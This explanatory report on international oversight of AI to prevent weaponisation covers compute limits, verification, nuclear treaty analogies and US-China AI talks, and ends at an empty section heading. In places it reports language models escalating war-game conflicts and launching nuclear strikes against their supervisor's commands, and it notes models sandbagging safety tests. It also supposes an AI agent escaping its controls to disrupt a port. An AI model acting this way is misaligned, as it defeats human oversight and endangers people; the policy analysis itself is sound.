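# International Sharing of Oversight over Advanced AI and Its Effect on Weaponisation

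## What shared oversight of AI means and what it is meant to prevent

Shared oversight of AI is an arrangement that gives more than one state information about powerful AI systems, checks on them, or a say over them. Its purpose is to prevent weaponisation, in which a state, an armed group or a single person uses an AI system as a weapon, as part of one, or to design or make one. A state that accepts the arrangement is a party to it. Verification means gathering evidence on whether parties keep their commitments.

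Little shared oversight of AI exists yet. Much of the thinking about it borrows from the control of nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. How far those lessons apply to AI depends first on what an AI system physically is.

### Chips, training and weights

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. It starts as a very long list of random numbers, called weights. During training, a computer feeds the model pieces of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this step an enormous number of times. Developers then train the model further, for instance on tasks with checkable answers. They measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations, or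 FLOP, it uses. Training produces a file of weights. To run the model, a stage called inference, an operator loads that file onto chips, which combine the weights with a user's question to compute an answer.

The chips are specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that do many calculations at once. Developers install them by the thousand in data centres, which are buildings with a large power supply, cooling, and fast links between the machines. Compute is the processing power the chips provide.

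A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, according to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*, yet a cluster of only a few GPUs can run the finished model. Serving millions of customers takes far more GPUs, but a weapons laboratory would not need to serve that many users.

Some of these ingredients are scarce and easy to see. A small number of factories produce nearly all high-end AI chips, and they rely on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, whose size and power draw make them hard to hide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares AI hardware to nuclear material because both have civilian and military uses, are expensive and countable, and come through a narrow supply chain.

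The weights of the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, take up about one terabyte and fit on a pocket drive. Copying them leaves the original in place. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that a state that deleted a dangerous model might be unable to prove to others that no copy remained. Counting chips is therefore a promising way to oversee training, but a much weaker way to oversee a model that already exists.

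### Three routes to weaponisation

The most obvious route to weaponisation is open military use. Armed forces use AI to pick targets, steer autonomous weapons (which select and attack targets without a further human decision), support nuclear command, and attack or defend computer networks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes one example, the US military's strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control. The strategy has three parts, "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI mainly serves the second, sorting incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to bring nuclear command and communications into the same system.

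States would have to agree that some military uses of AI are too dangerous. Detecting these uses is not the obstacle, because nobody is hiding them. Fujimoto and Benz, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, point to simulations from 2024 in which Rivera and colleagues gave five language models the role of national decision-makers. All five escalated conflicts, sometimes abruptly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. The simulations used models that are now old and cannot be used to estimate the odds of a real accident, but they show a kind of failure that a rival would want to know about.

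Covert military use of civilian AI is a standard worry, and it is the route that most resembles cheating on a nuclear treaty. Suppose a government tells its treaty partners that a data centre serves banks and hospitals, then spends part of each night using the same chips to design missile guidance or search for flaws in a neighbour's power grid. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that preventing war might require credible evidence that states are not militarising civilian AI, and likens the problem to the supervision of Europe's coal and steel industries after the Second World War. Diversion means moving declared material, chips or models to a forbidden use. Diverted uranium leaves a gap in the stock, but chips can be diverted without leaving their racks because only the calculation changes.

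The remaining route is non-state use, in which a terrorist group, a criminal gang or a lone individual uses a model for violence. Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* gives the example, also hypothetical, of a biological weapon designed with a frontier model's help, which would threaten people whichever bloc their government belonged to. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, considers the danger in cybersecurity already real, based on his company's model Claude Mythos Preview, and believes that biological risks may follow soon. Non-state actors can hardly afford to train a frontier model, so they would download one, steal one or misuse one over the internet. Oversight would then have to establish whether each state guards the models on its territory well enough.

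### Four degrees of oversight

Proposals differ most in how much power one state gains over another's AI. In the mildest, states exchange information about their systems, accidents or intentions, and each decides what to leave out. Diplomats call such steps confidence-building measures, which, as Fujimoto and Benz explain, reduce risk through openness rather than agreed limits. Examples include the dialogue on AI risks and the channel for AI incidents that China and the United States agreed on in September 2026, according to *Urgent* (2026), a dispatch from China's state news agency, Xinhua. Exchanging information can clear up a misunderstanding, but it does little about covert use, because a state that is cheating will not mention it.

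Under an inspection system, a party submits a declaration listing its relevant facilities, equipment or activities, and outside inspectors compare it with what they or their instruments find. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agency to do this, based on the nuclear model. Inspectors can report a violation but generally cannot forbid anything.

Under a veto, a party may not take certain steps unless the others consent. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses building this requirement into AI chips, which would run only what an agreed set of rules allows. If every approver must sign a change to the rules, any one of them can halt the whole industry. The paper raises the possibility that this is desirable, since AI development would then proceed only with the agreement of everyone with a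 major stake. A softer version requires only a fixed number of the approvers to sign, and lets a state that dislikes the new rules fall back on a basic set that always permits small computations. Even so, major states would probably refuse an arrangement that could shut them out of frontier research indefinitely.

Joint ownership is the fullest form of shared oversight. States build and run the systems together, as the United States proposed for dangerous nuclear activities in the Baruch Plan of 1946. For AI, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, which might make decisions by consensus. Part of the reasoning is that a rival may fear that one national leader will secretly order a surprise move with advanced AI, and a single country can hide the start of a training run more easily than a group of partners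 can.

A partnership could combine different degrees of sharing, with members owning its models jointly and outsiders receiving only redacted information. Other scholars classify institutions by what they do. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) summarises a 2023 survey by Maas and Villalobos that found seven institutional models, including bodies that build scientific consensus, coordinate policy or enforce restrictions.

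### The nuclear treaty and its inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, is an unequal bargain between states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 and all other parties. The first group (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help others get them. The other parties promise not to acquire them, and accept international checks on their peaceful nuclear material. In return they keep an "inalienable right" to civilian nuclear energy and a claim to share in its technology, and every party undertakes to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. A party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Khotcholava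 (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, finds disputes over all three parts of the bargain, namely disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The treaty's review conference of May 2026 ended in deadlock over Iran, and Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the conferences of 2015 and 2022 had also broken down over a single regional issue. By November, members of Iran's parliament were discussing withdrawal, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

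The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is older than the treaty, checks compliance with it. The agency's founding statute of 1957, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), gives it two tasks that can conflict. It must spread the benefits of atomic energy and ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help serves no military purpose. It pursues the second task through safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which it checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Staff may not take instructions from any government or disclose industrial secrets they learn at work. They report their findings to a Board of Governors with 35 member states, which can refer a suspected violation to the UN Security Council. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains that the IAEA, which had 178 member states in 2024, supplies information, while only the Security Council can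 impose sanctions or authorise force.

### Why a government might accept oversight

Any of the four degrees limits a government's freedom of action, and inspection may expose its secrets. The usual reason to accept these losses is to avoid an arms race. Suppose two rival states can each build AI weapons or hold back. Each would most like to build alone, would rather both hold back than both build, and would least like to hold back while the rival builds. Building therefore looks better to each state whatever the rival does, so both build and end up worse off than if both had held back. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, similarly argues that slowing AI development makes sense for one side only when it is confident that the other is slowing too.

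Verification changes the sum. Let W be the value to a state of building alone, R the value of mutual restraint and B the value of both building, so that W is greater than R and R greater than B. Let p be the chance that the rival discovers a secret programme early enough to catch up. A cheat then gets B with probability p and W otherwise, and honesty pays better when

p > (W − R) / (W − B).

With values of 4, 3 and 2, the inspectors need to succeed more than half the time. If building alone is worth 10 instead of 4, they need to succeed more than seven times in eight. These numbers are arbitrary, but in general, a more decisive weapon requires more reliable inspections. An honest state also has to weigh the risk of being left behind.

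Shared oversight is easier to justify for dangers from which no state seeks an advantage. Wagman observes that neither Washington nor Beijing gains from an AI system that escapes control or helps someone cause a biological catastrophe. For such dangers, each government mainly needs reassurance about the other. This reasoning applies well to the use of AI by non-state actors but poorly to a state's own military use. Wagman favours a pact on catastrophic risks but does not expect the two governments to agree on military use soon.

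Safety talks have some benefits even without a binding limit. Former US officials cited in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said the talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and weaknesses. Beijing can presumably learn something in return.

### The sceptic's case

Sceptics doubt that AI offers anything specific enough to control. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of device, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology used throughout the economy. Hatz reports that, for this reason, scholars mostly avoid calling the whole competition over AI an arms race, although they accept that it may contain one. A rule against weaponisation would have to separate forbidden uses from a vast number of ordinary ones that run on the same machines. Governments built the first nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI and have commercial secrets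 to protect. States also disagree about how great the risks are.

A further objection is that a treaty that counts large clusters could be out of date before its parties have ratified it. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls between threefold and sixtyfold each year. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, matching it in three years would take about 3,700 chips at the slow rate and less than one at the fast rate. The range is so wide that nobody should plan on either end of it. Barnett concludes that governments should act early and restrict some research as well, though a sceptic could take the same figures as a reason not to start.

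If AI gives a decisive military advantage, W in the sum above is very large, and the states whose consent matters most are also those with the most to hide. They may refuse to open military data centres at all. Fujimoto and Benz support arms control but also describe older criticisms of it: openness can reveal weaknesses for an enemy to exploit, limits can upset a balance of power that was keeping the peace, and treaties don't remove the underlying conflict of interest. They add that New START, which capped US and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, and that decades of negotiation have failed to give the Biological Weapons Convention a formal verification system. Biology resembles AI in the ways that most hinder verification, since private firms do much of the work, the skills have spread around the world, and nearly all of the research is dual-use.

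Supporters answer some of these objections. Hatz argues that the nuclear record is useful even where the technologies differ, because it helps to know in advance which methods would fail for AI. Baker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, thinks that suitable preparations could reduce the difficulties of verification to a level that nuclear arms control has already managed. Harack hopes to use computing techniques that let one side prove a fact about its calculations without revealing the data. But he warns that the current commercial versions were not built to withstand a determined attack by a great power, and that a fuller system would take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

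## Writing a rule against weaponisation that others can check

Inspectors could do little with a treaty rule that simply bans turning AI into a weapon, because they would not know which machine, file or act to look for.

In nuclear law, small differences in wording change what a rule covers. The IAEA's statute, reproduced in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, rules out help that furthers "any military purpose". Under the agency's model for its agreements with individual states, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), inspectors check that material from peaceful activities does not go into "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". A submarine reactor has a military purpose but is not an explosive device, so only the statute's wording would cover it.

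Drafters can test a proposed rule by asking what an observer would see if a party broke it, whether innocent activity could look the same, and how intrusive a check would have to be to tell the two apart.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles, set a rule that inspectors could check. It banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. The two carried different warheads, and Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured the neutrons each missile gave off, with little disruption to the missile forces' normal work. No comparable detector exists for AI. Researchers can partly trace how a model arrives at its answers, but their methods do not yet give evidence of future harm that experts everywhere would accept.

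### Why some technologies are easier to control

Almost every weapon is related to a civilian technology, yet states have limited some weapons and not others. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe attribute much of the difference to two properties of the technology.

One factor in how easily others can check a rule against weaponisation is distinguishability, meaning how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether developers make them in different ways, whether users deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, states need more monitoring to detect a violation.

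The other property is integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Cheap technologies with many uses tend to be highly integrated. Integration makes an inspection riskier for the inspected state, because an inspector checking one item may learn about many others. Vaynman and Volpe score military and civilian integration separately, since a technology can be common in one sector and rare in the other.

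States most easily agree to limit a technology when its military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart and it has few uses overall. If military use is hard to recognise but the technology has few uses, states can accept intrusive inspections because the inspectors learn little else. If the technology is widely used but its military form is obvious, states can monitor it from a distance. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspectors, since heavy guns and armour made battleships easy to recognise. When military use is hard to recognise and the technology is widely used, states need close inspections but can't accept them, because inspectors would learn too much else. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

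They tested the theory on 24 military technologies, some of which they split into periods, giving 29 cases. Long-range rockets are a particularly useful case because they changed category. In the 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spaceflight. The United States proposed a missile freeze with inspections of both, but the Soviet Union refused the inspections and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known surface sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed to limits. With spacecraft, military and peaceful uses became harder to tell apart. Once a craft could dock with a satellite to either repair or wreck it, neither government could devise an acceptable check, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons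 failed between 1978 and 1989.

Nuclear material scores low on both scales. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. Nuclear technology has few other uses, and its sites are usually separate from other facilities, so an inspector at a reactor learns almost nothing about a country's tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that inspectors would spy for Moscow, but only on nuclear technology.

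Chemical weapons are also hard to distinguish from civilian chemicals. Few military units handle the weapons, while the chemical industry supplies much of the economy. States still agreed to intrusive inspections in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, although companies pressed for limits to protect their trade secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. The features that distinguish a military system from a civilian one will usually be deep in its software, so an inspector would need access to its inner workings. Armed forces and businesses are also building AI into so many other systems that this access could expose far more than the treaty covers. They conclude that efforts to control military AI face insurmountable obstacles.

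That conclusion goes further than their evidence. AI is not among the 24 technologies because the study leaves out components and anything that merely improves other weapons, as AI often does. The scores do not fully separate success from failure either. Chemical and biological technology have had identical scores since 1953, yet chemical weapons have an inspection system and biological weapons do not. The theory also holds the available means of monitoring constant, whereas designers of AI verification hope to change them.

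States have also got around a bad score by writing a narrower rule. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 restricted only the battlefield use of chemical and biological weapons, which was the easiest part to observe, and did not cover research or stockpiles. A specific rule on AI may likewise be checkable even if a rule covering all "military AI" is not.

### Five candidate rules

The table puts five possible rules through the three questions.

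| Candidate rule | What an observer would see if a party broke it | Innocent activity that looks the same | Check needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI authority over nuclear launch | Probably nothing before a launch | AI that sorts warning data for a human commander | Access to nuclear command systems |
| Human involvement in lethal decisions | A strike, with no outward sign of who or what approved it | A strike that a person approved | Access to weapon software and combat records |
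| No help with biological or chemical weapons | Dangerous answers from a public model; nothing from a secret one | Help with vaccines, medicines or pesticides | Test questions for public models; entry to the laboratory for secret ones |
| Evaluation before wide deployment | A model on public offer with no test report | A small update to a model that has passed | Access for testers, without a copy of the weights |
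| A ceiling on training compute | A large site with heavy power use, but not the size of any one training run | Serving customers, scientific computing, several smaller runs | Records or measuring devices inside data centres |

A ban on giving AI authority over nuclear launch would be almost impossible to verify, but it may also need verification less than any other rule. Handing the launch decision to a machine brings a state little advantage, and its own population shares the risk of an error. Fujimoto and Benz cite 2025 simulations of 12 language models by Xu and colleagues, in which models launched nuclear strikes even against their supervisor's commands. No government should want that in its own forces, unless it fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack and wants retaliation to be automatic. The wording of the ban also leaves a gap, because a president who has six minutes to decide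 and sees only what an AI system has selected holds the authority formally but perhaps not in practice.

A diplomatic understanding at Shenzhen on human involvement in lethal decisions has the same gap in a worse form. "Involvement" could mean choosing each target, approving a list that the software suggests, or being able to call off an attack. Defence contractors already offer systems that assign tasks to drones automatically and propose "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. An officer who approves a hundred of these proposals in an hour is involved in some sense. A stricter text could require a named person to approve each target and the weapon to keep a sealed record. Inspectors could then examine the record if the army let them, but a software update could remove the approval step the day after they left.

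Outsiders can test whether a public model complies with a ban on helping with biological or chemical weapons, because a foreign government can put dangerous questions to it without asking permission. A harmful answer is good evidence of a breach, but a refusal is weaker evidence of compliance. The model may be deliberately underperforming (researchers call this sandbagging), and anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing. The rule is also hard to draft because the same knowledge, such as how a virus spreads, is useful to both vaccine designers and attackers. It therefore needs a list of forbidden tasks, but a precise public list might itself help an attacker. The rule mainly guards against terrorists and criminals, since a state's own weapons laboratory would use a model that foreign testers never see.

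Evaluation before wide deployment is the easiest of the five to observe, because nobody can release a product widely in secret. But the rule would not cover a model that only an army or an intelligence agency uses, because such a model is never widely deployed. Changing the text to "before any use outside the team that built it" would cover those models, but outsiders would find compliance harder to confirm because a breach would happen in private.

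A ceiling on training compute raises no question of purpose, but it still depends on how the treaty defines the quantity. The compute C that a training run uses is

C = N × r × u × t

where N is the number of chips, r the operations each chip can perform per second, u the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice, and t the time in seconds. Take 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second and reach 40% of that speed for 100 days. The total is about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A cluster of 2,000 chips reaches the same total in 500 days. A satellite image and an estimate of the power supply give a rough idea of N, but they reveal almost nothing about u or t, or about whether the chips were training one model, training five, or answering customers' questions. A treaty that limited the number of chips per site would be much simpler to check. It would also be cruder, and an operator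 could try to evade it by splitting a run across several sites.

### Data centres and mobile weapons

The most detailed assessment of what states could check is *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack, Trager and colleagues, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They examined agreements ranging from sharing knowledge to regulating weapons, and judged whether states could verify each one now and after five years of serious effort. They found that states cannot yet verify rules about computations in data centres but probably could after that effort. They rated the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" now and "limited" in five years.

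Their case for data centres starts with AI chips, which are easier to control than data or algorithms and so much better than other hardware that serious AI work requires them. Satellites and spies can't reveal what a chip is calculating, so the state under inspection would have to cooperate. In one of their schemes, the parties would install single-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build another, shared data centre that each side has checked for itself. The shared centre would run tests on sensitive information without releasing it.

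Harack and colleagues made pessimistic assumptions so that new technology would not soon overturn their conclusion. They assumed that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms will rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can do, and that a treaty may have to cover even secret work by armies and intelligence agencies. Under the first assumption, inspectors would have to check small data centres as well as large ones.

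For weapons, Harack and colleagues point to severe political sensitivity and technical limits that differ between military settings. A data centre stays in one place and depends on a power line, whereas a drone moves, carries its own small processor and may not come back. An army would also be unwilling to show a rival the software that guides its drones. Vaynman and Volpe note that inspecting one type of drone could expose weaknesses in others, and that even a visit to a civilian drone factory could reveal how many military drones a country could build in wartime.

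The two works agree about weapons but disagree about the rest. Vaynman and Volpe ask whether an inspector can tell military from civilian AI, and think the access this requires will be unacceptable. Harack and colleagues propose using machines to check something narrower, such as whether a computation followed an agreed rule, while keeping everything else hidden. If that works, a data centre could prove compliance without revealing its secrets, and the dead zone would shrink. The equipment to do this across the world's data centres does not exist, so the Oxford finding is a conditional forecast about engineering.

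### The military exemption

A rule that states could check may still cover very little if it exempts their armed forces. The NPT bans nuclear explosives but not other military uses of nuclear material, such as naval propulsion. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2023) traces how the negotiators of the model safeguards agreement dealt with these uses in paragraph 14.

Paragraph 14 lets a state take material out of safeguards. The state must first tell the agency about the planned activity and confirm that it has not promised to keep the material for peaceful use and will not make explosives from it while safeguards do not apply. The two sides then agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. Safeguards resume once the material returns to peaceful use, and the agency must know the total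 quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards. But the agency's consent covers only matters such as timing, procedure and reporting. It has no right to approve the military activity or to receive classified information about it.

The safeguards specialist Carlson (2021) explains that submarine fuel remains under the ban on nuclear weapons but may escape the checks that enforce it. Under the AUKUS pact, the United States and Britain are helping Australia to acquire eight nuclear-powered submarines. Critics, whose objections appear in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/1213*, put the fuel at four tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, enough for 160 explosive devices at 25 kilograms each. The three governments reject the implication. They said in a June 2026 statement, which the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, published as *Agenda item 11* (2026), that the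 IAEA would still be able to confirm that Australia had diverted no declared material.

Negotiators wrote the exemption more than fifty years ago, but nobody can yet judge from experience how well it works. Rockwood (2017), in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards*, found that no state had ever completed an arrangement. Canada came closest, in the late 1980s, before it gave up its submarine plans. Australia was still negotiating in June 2026. The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026) reported that September that South Korea had told the agency it wanted to begin talks on its own submarines. China objected at a Board of Governors meeting in November, and the United States answered that the agency has the authority to negotiate, according to Alaska Native News' *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*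 (2026).

The agreement between Brazil and Argentina instead applies safeguards to all nuclear material in all nuclear activities, and both countries regard propulsion as a peaceful use. Submarine fuel therefore formally remains within the safeguards system, under "special procedures".

Suppose that an AI treaty let a party withdraw chips from inspection for military work on the terms of paragraph 14. The party would report the number and type of chips, promise not to use them to break the treaty, and return them to inspection afterwards. Inspectors would still monitor commercial data centres, the companies that sell access to models, and each state's efforts to keep dangerous models away from criminals. But they would no longer see military training runs, targeting systems and tools for attacking computer networks, which are most of what a rival fears.

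The exemption would also be harder to contain than the nuclear one. Inspectors can measure returned uranium and compare it with the amount withdrawn, but a returned chip holds no record of the models it trained, and the army keeps their weights. Even a small allowance could be too large. If a country with a million AI chips withdrew a tenth of them, it would have 100,000 outside inspection, which is at the top of Barnett's range for training a frontier model.

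Canada's talks with the IAEA suggest a tighter design. Canada considered taking its uranium out of safeguards before sending it abroad for enrichment. The agency's staff wanted the withdrawal to come as late as possible, after the finished fuel had arrived in Canada. An AI treaty could likewise require developers to train and test every large model under inspection, and let the armed forces take a copy only afterwards. Inspectors would then know the size of each training run and the test results, but not how the armed forces used their copy or whether they trained it further, which may take far less compute than the original run. Canada also considered a direct transfer between militaries that would have bypassed paragraph 14 altogether. An AI treaty would need to close the equivalent route, in which an ally hosts a party's military computing on its own soil.

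### Limiting inputs instead of uses

Many of these difficulties come from trying to establish what somebody is using AI for. Nuclear inspectors largely avoid this problem by counting material. Under the IAEA model agreement, their goal is the timely detection of significant quantities of material being diverted to nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown", so an inspector who finds uranium missing does not have to prove that anyone is building a bomb.

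A limit on compute would work in the same way. A training run above the ceiling would be a breach whether the model was meant for military or civilian use, and inspectors could intervene before a weapon existed. They would not have to watch the whole industry. Nuclear safeguards exclude mining and ore processing and concentrate on the stages that yield material a state could readily make into a weapon. The equivalent for AI is the large cluster of specialised chips. Harack and colleagues expect such chips to remain central to AI even if its methods change, and consider strict control of a single stage of AI production useful in itself.

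The limit also stops harmless work, since it blocks a model for medicine or weather forecasting if that model is as large as a banned weapons model. Nuclear safeguards must avoid hampering economic development, which is manageable because nuclear technology has few uses. AI has many more, so the loss could be enormous. The parties could license large training runs that they consider harmless, but they would then be back to judging a model's purpose, and a large general-purpose model has no single purpose.

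A ceiling also misses small weapons models. Software that recognises vehicles from a drone needs a tiny fraction of the compute that a frontier model does. Developers can also give a small model some of a large model's abilities by training it on the large model's answers, a technique called distillation. The parties could lower the ceiling as algorithms improve, but each reduction would bring more universities, hospitals and ordinary companies under inspection, and the drone software would probably still fall below it.

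For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of capabilities. A treaty might forbid attacks on hospitals or power grids, whatever software carried them out, and the other parties would look for the effects without needing to inspect any code. But they could respond only after the damage, which might be tolerable for a drone strike but not for an engineered pandemic. Compute limits and tests before release therefore make most sense for the large general-purpose models that might help to cause a catastrophe, while rules of conduct are probably the most that states can check for the small models inside ordinary weapons.

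## What governments have agreed so far

No government has opened its military AI to foreign inspectors. As of December 2026, existing arrangements are mostly talks, declarations and joint research. These are the mildest degree of shared oversight, in which each state decides what to tell the others. The European Union has gone further, but only for civilian models.

### American and Chinese talks

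The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The talks did not continue after the change of US president in 2025. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to staffing. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side, and China sent officials from its foreign ministry's department for North America. Neither delegation came from an institution that both understood frontier models and had authority over them.

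In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans, not AI, would decide on any use of nuclear weapons. This was their first agreement on the issue, and China had reportedly resisted nuclear arms talks of any kind for months, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. The statement set no limit on AI in early warning or in systems that advise commanders, and it included no way to verify compliance. It was a statement by two leaders rather than a treaty, and Biden left office two months later.

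Donald Trump and Xi took up the subject again in Beijing in May 2026. China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington at first issued no matching statement. The two governments described the dialogue in similar words only in September, when Xi visited Washington. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) said that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. The White House then released a fact sheet late that Friday night, and China's State Council confirmed the main points the next day.

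ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the U.S. and Chinese passages. Each sets up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Neither mentions weapons, limits or checks. The White House calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, which is Trump's preferred name for it. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use this name, but the Chinese passage uses "AI" throughout.

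The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gave more detail in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each government would then learn how the other tests its models, but not necessarily what those models can do. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

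The dialogue may run into the same trouble as the Geneva talks. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the most experience in testing frontier models, but it cannot block a release, and companies submit their models voluntarily. The security agencies have more power but less experience with such tests. An executive order of June 2026 encourages but does not require developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, mainly to assess its use in cyberattacks. China spreads responsibility over several ministries and security bodies, and none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. Asia Society accepts that mistrust is fundamental, but argues that a summit promise will achieve little until each government has an institution that can carry it out. It expects one to two years of work to produce some mixture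 of expert exchanges, political supervision and narrow confidence-building measures, probably starting with cybersecurity and the misuse of biology.

### What a hotline can do

Commentators have likened the incident channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. American and Soviet negotiators agreed on the hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, during which messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive. It first used a pair of teleprinters, because written messages gave each side a record and time to think, and made translators less likely to make a mistake under pressure.

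The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it from a carrier in the Mediterranean. Soviet commanders nearby could have taken this for American entry into the war. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the planes were going only to investigate.

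An AI channel could help in a similar way. Suppose an AI agent that an American company is testing escapes its controls and disrupts a Chinese port. Beijing sees an attack from American computers and has to decide whether Washington ordered it. Washington could use the channel to quickly explain what happened, give the technical details needed to stop the agent, and invite questions. The channel could be equally useful if a criminal group used one country's model against the other and neither government was responsible.

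The message helps only if the recipient believes it, and a government that had ordered the attack could send the same one. A hotline also carries only what the sender chooses to report. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme in the 1970s and 1980s, while the Moscow hotline was working, and Washington learned nothing about it through the hotline. Similarly, an AI incident channel can prevent a war that starts from a misunderstanding, but it cannot detect or stop weaponisation.

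China and the United States have also found it hard to use their existing hotlines. They agreed on a link between their leaders in 1998 and one between their defence ministries in 2008. In April 2001, after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan, US officials struggled for hours to reach anyone in Beijing with authority to discuss it. In August 2022, China cancelled talks between senior commanders because the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, Nancy Pelosi, had visited Taiwan. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The two countries restored military contacts at the end of 2023.

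These failures were more political than technical. Chinese officers usually need political approval before they can speak for their government in a crisis, and Beijing has sometimes withheld contact to show displeasure. Some Chinese strategists also fear that a dependable hotline would encourage American forces to take more risks near China's coast. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications and to create the AI channel. Some AI incidents could unfold in minutes, and a channel where replies take hours might be of little use in those cases.

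The new channel still has no rules for its use. Berkowitz noted in September that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to use it for, or what each side would have to report. By mid-November, public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

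Nuclear diplomacy offers a model for filling these gaps. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, and of any unidentified objects detected by their missile-warning systems. They also agreed to give advance notice of some missile tests. In 1987, they agreed to open centres in each capital, staffed day and night, to exchange such notices. A similar agreement on AI might require an alert when a developer loses control of a frontier model, when someone steals its weights, or when an AI agent damages critical infrastructure abroad.

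Thresholds based on a model's capabilities would be harder to agree on. Under the June executive order, US agencies use a benchmark to decide which models need evaluation, and it is classified because the threshold could reveal what the agencies know about cyberattacks. The US is unlikely to share that benchmark with China. Events such as theft or damage are better triggers, since both countries can describe them without disclosing how they test models.

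### The Shenzhen understanding

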